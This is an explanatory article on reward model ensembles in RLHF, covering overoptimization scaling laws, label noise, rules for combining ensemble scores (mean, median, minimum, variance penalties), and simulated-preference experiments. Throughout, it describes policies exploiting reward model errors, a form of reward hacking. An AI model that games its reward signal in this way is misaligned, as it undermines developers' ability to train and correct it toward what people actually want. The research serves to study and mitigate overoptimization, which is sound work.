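# Reward model ensembles, weight averaging and conservative score combination

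## Learned reward models and what happens when they are optimized too hard

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to fit language models to human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they would pick, and developers then train the language model (the policy) to produce responses that score highly. The reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons and gets some responses wrong, so training for high scores steers the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers proposed reward model ensembles and weight averaging as remedies. An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines their scores into one, while weight averaging merges the models into one by averaging their parameters.

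### From pairs of responses to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used a method that later work has largely kept. Labelers read a Reddit post with two summaries of it and picked the better one. The researchers built the reward model from a language model they had already trained to write such summaries, adding a small output layer that turns the network's final state into a single number. They then trained the whole network to give the preferred summary the higher number.

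The link between numbers and choices comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that labelers will choose A about 73% of the time. If the labeler chose A, the training loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeler chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and the gradient on the score difference is nearly three times as large (0.73 versus 0.27).

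The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that this arbitrary offset is harmless when one reward model ranks responses to one prompt, but that it ruins some ways of combining several models. If each model has its own zero, the lowest or median score among them is meaningless. They add a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair toward zero. Stiennon and colleagues instead shifted all scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

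### Two ways of optimizing against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. A developer draws n responses from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. As n grows, the selection becomes stricter and the chosen responses look less like the policy's typical output.

KL distance puts a number on that departure. Take a response from the optimized policy, compute the logarithm of how much more probable it has become than it was under the initial policy, and average over many responses. The unit is the nat, and zero means that nothing has changed. For best-of-n the distance has a closed form:

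KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by replacing each response with its rank under the reward model, expressed as a number u between 0 and 1. A single random draw has a uniform u, and the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] = −1/n, this equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. Ties make the true divergence smaller, so the formula is in general an upper bound, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves. It gives 0.64 nats for best-of-4, 3.2 for best-of-64 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Because the growth is logarithmic, reaching large divergences soon takes an impractical number of samples.

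Reinforcement learning goes further, since it changes the policy itself. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which raises the probability of high-scoring responses in many small steps. Left alone it can wander very far, so developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − η · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy under training, π₀ the initial policy and η a coefficient that the developer sets. If training has made a response 7.4 times as probable as it was initially (the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2) and η is 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.2 from that response's reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early example of applying the penalty to language models. Stiennon and colleagues used it to keep the policy's responses varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward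 model was trained.

Eisenstein and colleagues object that the penalty does not directly address the reward model's errors, and that it also holds the policy back where moving would be a real improvement. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows theoretically that the penalty's effectiveness depends on how the reward errors are distributed. If the errors are light-tailed (huge errors are extremely rare), loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the model they started from.

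The two methods also use very different amounts of KL distance. According to OpenAI's April 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach the same distance.

### Overoptimization, and an experiment that measures it

The fall that OpenAI describes is overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or drops. Stiennon and colleagues observed it when they trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and had labelers compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Beyond some point, labelers liked them less and less while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's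 predictions were anti-correlated with the labelers' choices.

Mapping such a curve with human judges is expensive because every point needs many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as ground truth. This gold reward model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, by best-of-n and by PPO. Because the gold model takes little compute to run, they could score the optimized responses at every stage and plot gold score against KL distance.

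One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses, by a small reward model's score, was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which the small model scored at 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge, and the gold model scored at −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. Results for a single prompt are erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

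Those averages followed two simple curves. With d standing for the square root of the KL distance, the gold score was

- for best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)
- for reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

The coefficient α is the initial gain in gold score per unit of distance d, and β is the rate at which that gain decays. In best-of-n, the average gain per unit falls by β with each further unit of d, so the curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or best-of-1,400, and the gold score falls beyond it. In reinforcement learning, the average gain falls by β only each time d grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so the gold score climbs and declines more slowly for a given distance. Gao and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning curve cannot be right very near the origin, where its slope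 is infinite. They chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it at n = 60,000.

They also offered a reading of the two coefficients, with labels from a taxonomy of Goodhart's law (the adage that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure). Part of what any selection picks up is noise. If a reward model's score equals true quality plus independent Gaussian noise, the expected true gain is only a fraction of the apparent gain:

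Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of every apparent improvement comes from noise. Gao and colleagues connect this loss with α and measure it by how far α falls below the slope of the learned reward. Noise of this kind cannot make quality fall, because quality still rises by a fixed fraction of each increase in the learned reward. They attribute the decline to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons that longer answers won may keep preferring length after it stops helping. They represent this effect with β, which shrank steadily as they used larger reward models, whereas α under reinforcement learning hardly changed.

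The study also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons scored barely better than chance, and that beyond that point more data always helped. The KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier along the curve, without raising the curve itself, although the researchers warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of this design. The experiment treats the gold model's scores as correct even when they are wrong about what people want, so it measures the gap between small reward models and a larger one, but not the gap between labels and people's actual preferences. The gold model and the models it evaluated were also all built on the GPT-3 architecture.

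The curves also fit reasonably well outside that setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic fit.

What Gao and colleagues could not find was a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL distance, the achievable gain grows like

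√min(log M, K)

The best of m draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. A KL budget of K nats lets a policy select about as harshly as picking the best of e^K responses, but M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, so the smaller of e^K and 2M limits the gain. A developer should therefore let the KL distance grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by about 40%.

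Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and best-of-n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model with clean labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M. With noisy labels, log M did very slightly better than √(log M), so the evidence is strong for logarithmic growth but weaker for the square root. They did not train a policy, and instead selected or reweighted responses they had already sampled.

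### Label noise

The labels Gao and colleagues used were perfectly consistent, but human labelers often disagree. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers on their own project agreed with one another on 73% of summary comparisons. The trained labelers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, also agreed about 73% of the time. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers. Newer measurements are similar but vary by task. *HREF* (2024) reports average agreement of 67% over 11 kinds of instruction, and the annotators in *RMB* (2024) agreed on 70% of comparisons for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness.

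Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, summarize the range of agreement between human annotators as 60 to 75% and imitate it by flipping a random 25% of the gold model's labels. This has become a common setting, but it corresponds to the noisy end of the human range. Two annotators who each independently depart from the true label 25% of the time agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs. Reproducing 73% agreement would require flipping about 16% of the labels.

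Random label flips weaken the signal without favoring any particular wrong answer. Even when one response is plainly better, the label is correct only 75% of the time, so a reward model needs more data to recover the same ranking. Real disagreement probably occurs mostly on close calls. Aouad and colleagues imitate this by drawing each label from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of their labels.

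In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained policies on preference labels from three sources: crowd workers, a pool of 13 simulated annotators with 25% of labels flipped, and GPT-4 with one fixed prompt. With the human labels and the noisy simulated ones, the policies' win rates rose and then fell as the learned reward increased. With the consistent GPT-4 labels, win rates did not fall. Noise cannot be the only cause of overoptimization, because Gao and colleagues also found it with noise-free labels. But noise seems to make the reward model worse and to make win rates peak earlier, so a remedy that works on clean labels still needs to be tested on noisy ones.

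### Why several reward models might be harder to exploit

The variance formula above also shows how averaging several reward models could help. If noise and true quality have equal variance, half of each apparent gain is real. Averaging the scores of five reward models with independent errors cuts the noise variance to a fifth, which raises the real share from 1/2 to 5/6. A response that one model greatly overrates will probably get ordinary scores from the other four, and a developer can discount it further by giving extra weight to the low scores.

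This argument assumes that the models' errors are independent. If all five models make the same mistake on the same response, averaging them leaves the real share at 1/2, and even the lowest of the five scores is too high. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with nearly identical accuracy on held-out comparisons can disagree about the responses an optimized policy produces. An ensemble relies on this disagreement, and its size depends on how the members came to differ.

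## Ways to combine several reward scores into one

A combining rule turns the scores of an ensemble's members into the single number that best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning optimizes. The oldest rule in this line of work is averaging. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's comparisons of one- to two-second clips. They fitted several reward predictors, each to its own random resample of the comparisons, then normalized each predictor separately and averaged the results. They used disagreement among the predictors only to choose which clips to show people next, and found that this hurt performance on some tasks. Later methods lower the reward where members disagree.

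### Five rules applied to four responses

Call the members' scores on one response r₁ to r_k, where k is the number of members. Let m be their mean and v their variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

v = (1/k) · Σ (rᵢ − m)²

The standard deviation s is the square root of v. The common rules are:

- **Mean:** the reward is m.
- **Median:** the reward is the middle score when the scores stand in order.
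- **Minimum**, or worst-case rule: the reward is the lowest score.
- **Mean minus standard deviation:** the reward is m − c·s, with a coefficient c that is often 1.
- **Mean minus λ times variance**, or uncertainty-weighted rule: the reward is m − λ·v, where the developer chooses λ.

Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum and the variance rule. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) compares the mean with the mean minus an adjustable multiple of the standard deviation, which it calls the "lower confidence bound".

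The differences are easiest to see on invented scores. Suppose five members score four responses to the same prompt. Response A is sound and familiar. B is poor, but one member badly overrates it. C is poor too, and all five members overrate it. D is better than A but unlike anything in the training data, so the members are unsure of it. With c = 1 and λ = 0.5, the rules give these rewards:

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − s | Mean − 0.5·v |
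|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| B: overrated by one member | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| C: overrated by all members | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| D: good but unfamiliar | 1.8, 0.6, 2.2, 1.4, 2.0 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 0.60 | 1.03 | 1.44 |

Only the mean ranks the poor response, B, above A, because B's one score of 4.0 outweighs its four scores near 0.5. Only the minimum ranks the better response, D, below A, because a single member gave D a 0.6. C ranks first under every rule. Its five scores agree as closely as A's do, so the penalties barely lower its combined score.

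Each rule tolerates a different number of bad scores. A single member with a large enough error can raise the mean by any amount. The median of five scores tolerates wild errors from two members but fails with three. The minimum is too high only when all five members overrate a response. Unlike the other alternatives to the mean, the median makes no deduction for disagreement, and it gives D a score of 1.8, higher than the mean.

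The two penalty rules look alike but behave differently. Suppose four members give a response the same score and the fifth scores it higher by an amount δ. The mean rises by δ/5. The standard deviation is 2δ/5, so the mean minus one standard deviation falls by δ/5, and a policy gains nothing by exploiting the fifth member at all. The variance is 4δ²/25, so with λ = 0.5 the variance rule changes the reward by

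0.2·δ − 0.08·δ²

This is positive until δ reaches 2.5, so a policy can still gain from one member's moderate overrating. The gain is largest at δ = 1.25, where it is 0.125. In general, the maximum gain is 1/(4λ(k − 1)), so it is larger when λ or the ensemble is smaller. With λ = 0.1 and five members, it is 0.625.

Squaring also makes the variance rule penalize mild disagreement less. D loses 0.57 under the standard-deviation rule but only 0.16 under the variance rule. In the table, any λ between about 0.10 and 1.90 ranks A above B and D above A. Below that range B ranks above A, and above it D ranks below A. Coste and colleagues got their best results for best-of-n with λ = 0.5 and found that many other values worked about as well.

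Both penalty rules can rank a response below one that every member scored lower. Under the variance rule, B's reward is 0.22, although no member scored it below 0.4. A response that all five members scored at 0.3 would get 0.3 and rank above B. The mean, the median and the minimum never produce this reversal.

### How the number of members changes the minimum

Taking the minimum score requires no coefficient, which Coste and colleagues count as a major advantage, but the rule still becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. If the members' scores on a response are independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest of five lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of ten 1.54, and the lowest of a hundred 2.51. Using the minimum of five members is therefore roughly like subtracting 1.16 standard deviations from the mean, and going from five members to ten makes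 the rule stricter by a third even if the new members are no better or worse than the old ones.

A lower reward does no harm by itself. If members disagreed equally about every response, taking the minimum would lower every score by about the same amount, and on average the ranking would match the mean's. Rankings change only when members disagree more about some responses than others. In the table, C leads A by exactly 1.0 under all five rules because the members disagree equally about both, while D, with nine times A's standard deviation, drops below A under the strictest rule.

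Adding members has an advantage as well, since each new member is another chance that somebody scores a bad response correctly. With the penalty rules a developer can have that benefit without becoming stricter, because the expected variance hardly depends on how many members there are. (The formula above, which divides by k, comes out at 80% of the underlying variance for five members and 90% for ten.)

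### Giving the scores a common zero and scale

These methods assume that a score of 1.0 means the same thing from every ensemble member. Training on comparisons does not ensure this, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. The constant can differ between models and between prompts.

Suppose that on the prompt in the table the fifth member's constant is 4 lower than the others'. Its scores become −3 for A, 0 for B, −2 for C and −2 for D. The fifth member now gives every response its lowest score, so the minimum reproduces that member's ranking, with B first and A last. The minimum is meant to guard against one member's mistake, but here the member that made the mistake decides every comparison. The variance rule fails too. The shift brings the fifth member's score for B close to the other four, so the members seem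 to disagree very little about B, which gets 0.38, while A gets −1.08. The mean keeps its original ranking because the shift lowers every response's average by 0.8.

The extra loss term that Eisenstein and colleagues use removes this freedom. With r⁺ as the score of the preferred response in a pair and r⁻ as the score of the other, the full loss for the pair is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + γ · (r⁺ + r⁻)²

with a small positive coefficient γ. Under this loss, a pair that scored 5.2 and 4.2 moves to 0.5 and −0.5, with the same difference and the same predicted preference. Each member then has its zero halfway between the two responses people compared, and since every member sees the same pairs, the zeros line up. On new prompts they line up only as well as the networks generalize. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source,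 already have a fixed zero, and Eisenstein and colleagues combined those without the extra term.

Christiano and colleagues dealt with a simpler version of the problem. They normalized the rewards to zero mean and a constant standard deviation because, as they note, comparisons leave the rewards' offset undetermined. One adjustment per predictor was enough because each agent learned a single game or movement. A language model answers thousands of prompts, and one adjustment per ensemble member cannot correct an offset that varies by prompt.

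Scale is less of a problem than the zero point, because under the formula a score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference. But a member that has overfitted its training data exaggerates differences and so dominates an average. The variance rule is also sensitive to the scale of the whole ensemble. Dividing every score in the table by ten shrinks the means tenfold but the variances a hundredfold. With λ still at 0.5, B gets 0.110 and A gets 0.100, so the poor response wins again. A value of λ from one experiment therefore cannot be reused for reward models with a different spread of scores. The standard-deviation rule avoids this problem because the mean and standard deviation shrink by the same factor.

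### Estimates of one target and scores for different goals

These rules are meant for ensemble members that estimate the same thing, such as which response people would prefer. Developers also combine reward models that measure different things, such as helpfulness and safety, and can use the same arithmetic to do it. A gap between those scores doesn't mean that either one is wrong. If a response gets 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, a disagreement penalty with λ = 0.5 would cut its mean of 2 to 1.5 and rank it below a response that gets 1.6 on both, only because its scores are uneven. How much helpfulness to give up for safety is a value judgment that more reward models, or better agreement among them, cannot settle.

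A system can combine scores both within an ensemble and across objectives if it keeps the two steps separate. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a recommender system that chooses and arranges sets of items for users. For each objective that has an ensemble, the system takes the mean of the members' scores and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation, so uncertainty about one objective is not confused with conflict between objectives. The members start from different random initializations and train on different batches of the data stream, which is intended to make their errors less alike. According to the paper, any bias the members share remains uncorrected. The paper's comparison between one reward model and an ensemble covers the whole scoring pipeline, so it does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

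### One formula behind the mean, the variance penalty and the minimum

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the mean, the variance rule and the minimum from a single expression. The paper treats the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p over its possible values. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score equal probability, so with five members each pᵢ is 1/5.

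Now imagine an adversary who may replace the probabilities p with others, q, in order to make the expected reward as low as possible. Moving away from p costs the adversary β times the KL divergence between q and p. (This β is a new positive number, unrelated to the coefficient in the overoptimization curves of Gao and colleagues.) The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

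R = minimum over q of [ Σ qᵢ·rᵢ + β · Σ qᵢ · log(qᵢ/pᵢ) ]

To solve it, let Z be the average of e^(−r/β) under p, and define the weights

q*ᵢ = pᵢ · e^(−rᵢ/β) / Z

These are the original probabilities tilted toward the low scores. Substituting them into the definition of KL divergence shows that, for any q at all, the bracket equals −β·log Z plus β times the KL divergence from q to q*. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals q*. So the adversary's best choice is q*, and the reward is

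R = −β · log E[e^(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the members.

The familiar rules follow from changing β. When β is large, tilting is expensive and the adversary stays close to p. Expanding the logarithm in powers of 1/β gives

R = m − v/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

where κ₃, the third central moment, measures how lopsided the scores are. As β goes to infinity, only the mean survives. If the scores follow a normal distribution, every term after the second is exactly zero, and the result is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). When β goes to zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score at almost no cost. For k members the formula always lies between the minimum and the minimum plus β·log k, so it converges to the minimum.

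Response B shows how the exact formula and its normal approximation part ways:

| β | Exact formula for B | Variance rule for B, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | −8.62 |

At β = 1 the adversary cuts the weight on the fifth member's score of 4.0 from 20% to 0.7% and moves the difference to the other four, which is a reasonable response to a single high outlier. The variance rule deducts far more because it treats the spread as symmetric, as if scores far below the mean were as plausible as the one far above it, and omits the large positive κ₃ term that would correct this. Hahami and colleagues point out that no reweighting of the members can justify a reward below the lowest member's score, because an average of scores is never smaller than the smallest of them. For D, whose scores are only mildly lopsided, the exact formula gives 1.42 at β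 = 1, very close to the variance rule's 1.44. This value falls below A's reward once β drops under about 0.25, so D's reward moves gradually toward the low value that the minimum gives it as the adversary's penalty for reweighting shrinks.

They still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, on statistical grounds. Five scores give a rough estimate of the variance, with a relative error of about 71%, and an even rougher estimate of anything more detailed. The exact formula also comes out too high on average when computed from a few members, and with a small β one low score can dominate it. They infer from the variance rule's success in experiments that real ensembles produce fairly symmetric scores. That may be true of ordinary responses, but symmetry is least likely to hold for responses like B, which a cautious rule is meant to catch.

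The derivation also suggests a value for λ. Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning (η in the previous section), which gives λ = 1/(2η) and leaves nothing to tune. They add that the two coefficients play different roles and need not be equal. Coste and colleagues trained policies with λ = 0.1 and a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50, 500 times as large. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may have been compensating for ensemble members whose disagreement is a poor measure of their actual error. If the disagreement is wrong by a large factor, a λ derived from theory will be wrong by the same factor.

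Part of that trouble comes from the labels. The training data records only which response won, whether people would split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. The paper proposes training on stated confidence instead, scored with the Brier score (the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome). It also suggests replacing the ensemble with one reward model whose last layer has a probability distribution over its weights, which gives a normal distribution for each reward in a single pass. For scores with extreme outliers, it recommends averaging only the worst part of the distribution, a compromise between the minimum and the mean. Averaging the two lowest of the five scores in the table gives 0.95 for A, 0.45 for B and 1.00 for D.

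The same paper also derives the formula with its signs reversed, +β·log E[e^(r/β)], from a Bayesian argument with no adversary, in which the policy favors responses according to how likely they are to be excellent. Under this version, uncertainty raises the reward. At β = 1, B scores 2.50, more than C, because the formula takes the scores at face value and gives heavy weight to a one-in-five chance of a reward of 4.0. Choosing the cautious version therefore depends on assuming that high, disputed scores are more likely to be errors than signs of an excellent response.

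### Unequal weights, and weights fitted to an outside standard

Averaging weights every member equally. It has a theoretical basis if the members are independent draws from the same source. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a rate of convergence for the mean of n reward models under that assumption, using separate training runs as its example. As n grows, the mean approaches the average of the source, including any bias that all the runs share.

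When members differ in quality, unequal weights can do better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023), each member encodes its input as a probability distribution, and its weight grows with the KL divergence between that distribution and a fixed Gaussian. A member that has learned nothing about an input tends to output the Gaussian, so it gets little weight. The paper introduces this weighting to limit the effect of outliers when many different people supply the preferences. It is a weaker defense against exploitation, because a member may be confident about a response it overrates.

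Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, fit the weights to a small set of responses whose quality they can check independently. (SLOP stands for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, which is a weighted sum of log-probabilities or reward scores.) Their pool may contain reward models and ordinary language models, which contribute the log-probability they assign to a response. The combined score is

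ω₁·s₁ + ω₂·s₂ + … + ω_m·s_m

and the weights ω can be any real numbers. They need not sum to one, and they can be negative.

To calibrate the weights, the researchers take about 200 prompts, sample many responses to each from one of the language models, and give every response a gold reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. All weights start at 1. The algorithm subtracts the sampling model's own score from each combined score, so that the model's preferences do not count twice, and uses the result to set the probability of selecting each response. It then adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to raise the average gold reward of the selected responses, with an optional term that stops the weights from growing without limit. Afterwards, a developer can select responses at random with those probabilities or always take the one with the highest combined score.

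The negative weights proved useful in a test on multiple-choice science questions with images. Wang and colleagues paired a 7-billion-parameter model with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. When that accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing on these questions, the fitted weight became negative. A score that is reliably higher for wrong answers is informative once someone has checked its direction. A rule based only on disagreement could not detect this, because disagreement does not show which side is wrong.

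They also pooled four small language models on grade-school math problems. With Qwen2-1.5B generating the responses, a single sample was correct 44% of the time. Selection with equal weights reached 56%, and always taking the top response under the fitted weights reached 66%. The best simpler best-of-n baseline reached 63%. Almost all the fitted weight went to Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest model in the pool, while Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2 itself received negative weights. With Phi-3.5-mini generating the responses, a single sample was correct 82% of the time, and equal and fitted weights both reached about 84%. Calibration therefore helped most when a strong model judged a weaker model's answers, and much of the gain came from giving more weight to the more reliable judge.

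These tests involve models' log-probabilities and answers that a program can check, so they are easier than tests on open-ended preferences. A developer without such a standard would need human judgments for the calibration set. The weights are also fitted to responses from an untrained policy, and they may no longer be right after reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes.

Wang and colleagues also work out the best weights in an idealized case with two possible answers and normally distributed scores. The ideal weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where μ lists how strongly each member favors the correct answer on average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the members' scores. Members with noisy scores get less weight, and so do members that repeat what others already contribute. The formula also shows what overlap costs. If m members are equally good, each with noise variance σ₀²,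 and every pair has correlation ρ, the accuracy of the pool is

Φ( √( m / (σ₀² · (1 + ρ·(m − 1))) ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ₀ = 1, one member is right 84% of the time. Five independent members are right 98.7% of the time, but five members with a correlation of 0.5 only 90%, and no number of such members gets past 92%.

Estimating those ideal weights from real scores is harder. On the math problems, the estimated weights came close to the fitted weights in three of the four settings, but when Gemma-3-1B generated the responses, they did no better than taking a single sample. The covariance matrix in that setting was nearly singular, so small errors in estimating it caused large errors in the weights. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) tested a more stable version that regularizes the covariance estimate and allows only non-negative weights that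 sum to one. With five members and best-of-32, it selected responses statistically indistinguishable in quality from those a plain average selected.

### Three premises behind a cautious rule

Most developers don't have an outside standard that covers every prompt, so the remaining option is to be cautious when the reward models disagree. The argument for this approach depends on three premises, and the responses in the table violate them in different ways.

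First, for every bad response, at least one member must not overrate it. Coste and colleagues state that optimizing the minimum will not lead to overoptimization as long as this condition holds. The other rules need more than one such member. The median needs a majority, and the penalties need enough of them, scoring far enough below the others, to create a visible spread. Every member overrates C, so no rule that uses only the members' scores can distinguish it from a response that deserves a 2.0.

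The second premise is that members mostly agree about good responses. Otherwise a penalty on disagreement also penalizes quality. D is the case where this does harm, because members that learned from the same comparisons will tend to agree where there were many comparisons and disagree where there were few. A strict rule then steers the policy toward familiar responses. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that taking the minimum score can reduce performance because it is so conservative. The KL penalty has the same drawback. A disagreement penalty is more selective than the KL penalty only if members can recognize some unfamiliar responses as good.

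The third premise is that optimization does not find the exceptions to the first two, which will exist even if those premises hold for nearly all responses. Suppose each of five members overrates one bad response in ten, independently of the others. All five then overrate the same response one time in 100,000, and a best-of-1,000 search has about a 1% chance of drawing such a response. If their mistakes overlap enough that all five are wrong one time in 1,000, the chance is 63%. Reinforcement learning searches harder than that, and an exception that was rare at the start of training can become the policy's usual answer. Eisenstein and colleagues call the relationship between policy and reward model "semi-adversarial" for this reason. An ensemble that is safe under best-of-16 can therefore fail under a long training run with the same members and the same combination rule.

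## How much each combining rule helps: the experiments with simulated preferences

Coste and colleagues tested the mean, minimum and variance rules on language models, using both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. They followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, but used public models and data and added label noise.

### The setup

The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. The researchers built the reward models from Pythia models of the same size or smaller, replacing the layer that predicts words with an output that gives a single score. The resulting reward models had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model was the 7-billion-parameter reward model that Dubois and colleagues had trained on human preferences for AlpacaFarm.

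After initial training on 10,000 instructions with example answers, the policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts. The gold model scored both, and the researchers labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then made a second version of the dataset with a random 25% of the labels reversed. Reward models trained on this data reached 60 to 75% accuracy on held-out comparisons.

Each ensemble had five reward models, trained with the same settings and differing only in their random seed. The seed determines the starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the training comparisons. Every model trained on the whole dataset, because training on part of it gave a higher validation loss. The models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same comparisons, including the same wrong labels in the noisy version, which left them little room to differ.

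### Best-of-n

Coste and colleagues sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which corresponds to a KL distance of about 8.4 nats. Sampling and scoring them took about 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor. To avoid drawing fresh samples for every smaller n, they sorted the N responses to a prompt by learned score and computed how often each one would win a random draw of n. The response in place i, counting from the worst, wins with probability

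C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four responses and n = 2, the best one wins 3/6 of the draws, the second-best 2/6 and the third 1/6. The method uses every sample, but the estimate gets noisier as n grows, and at n = 12,500 it depends on a single response per prompt.

With 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules performed up to about 30% better than the average single model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% better when they were noisy. The abstract of the paper by Coste and colleagues says "up to 70%", including in the version published at ICLR 2024, but the body gives the higher figure. The minimum and variance rules did not overoptimize in either condition, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

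Both percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold model's scale. If a gold score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the gain is 75%, but adding 1 to every score would make the same gain 21%. Coste and colleagues also measured win rates, which don't depend on the zero point. They compared the gold scores prompt by prompt and counted how often each ensemble's response beat a single model's, averaged over the five single models. A method no better than a single model would win 50% of the time.

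| Reward models and labels | Optimization | Mean | Minimum | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44M, clean | best-of-n | 54.9% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| 44M, 25% reversed | best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 7M, 25% reversed | best-of-n | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| 1.3B, 25% reversed | best-of-n | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| 44M, clean | PPO | 58.1% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| 44M, 25% reversed | PPO | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
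| 7M, 25% reversed | PPO | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| 1.3B, 25% reversed | PPO | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

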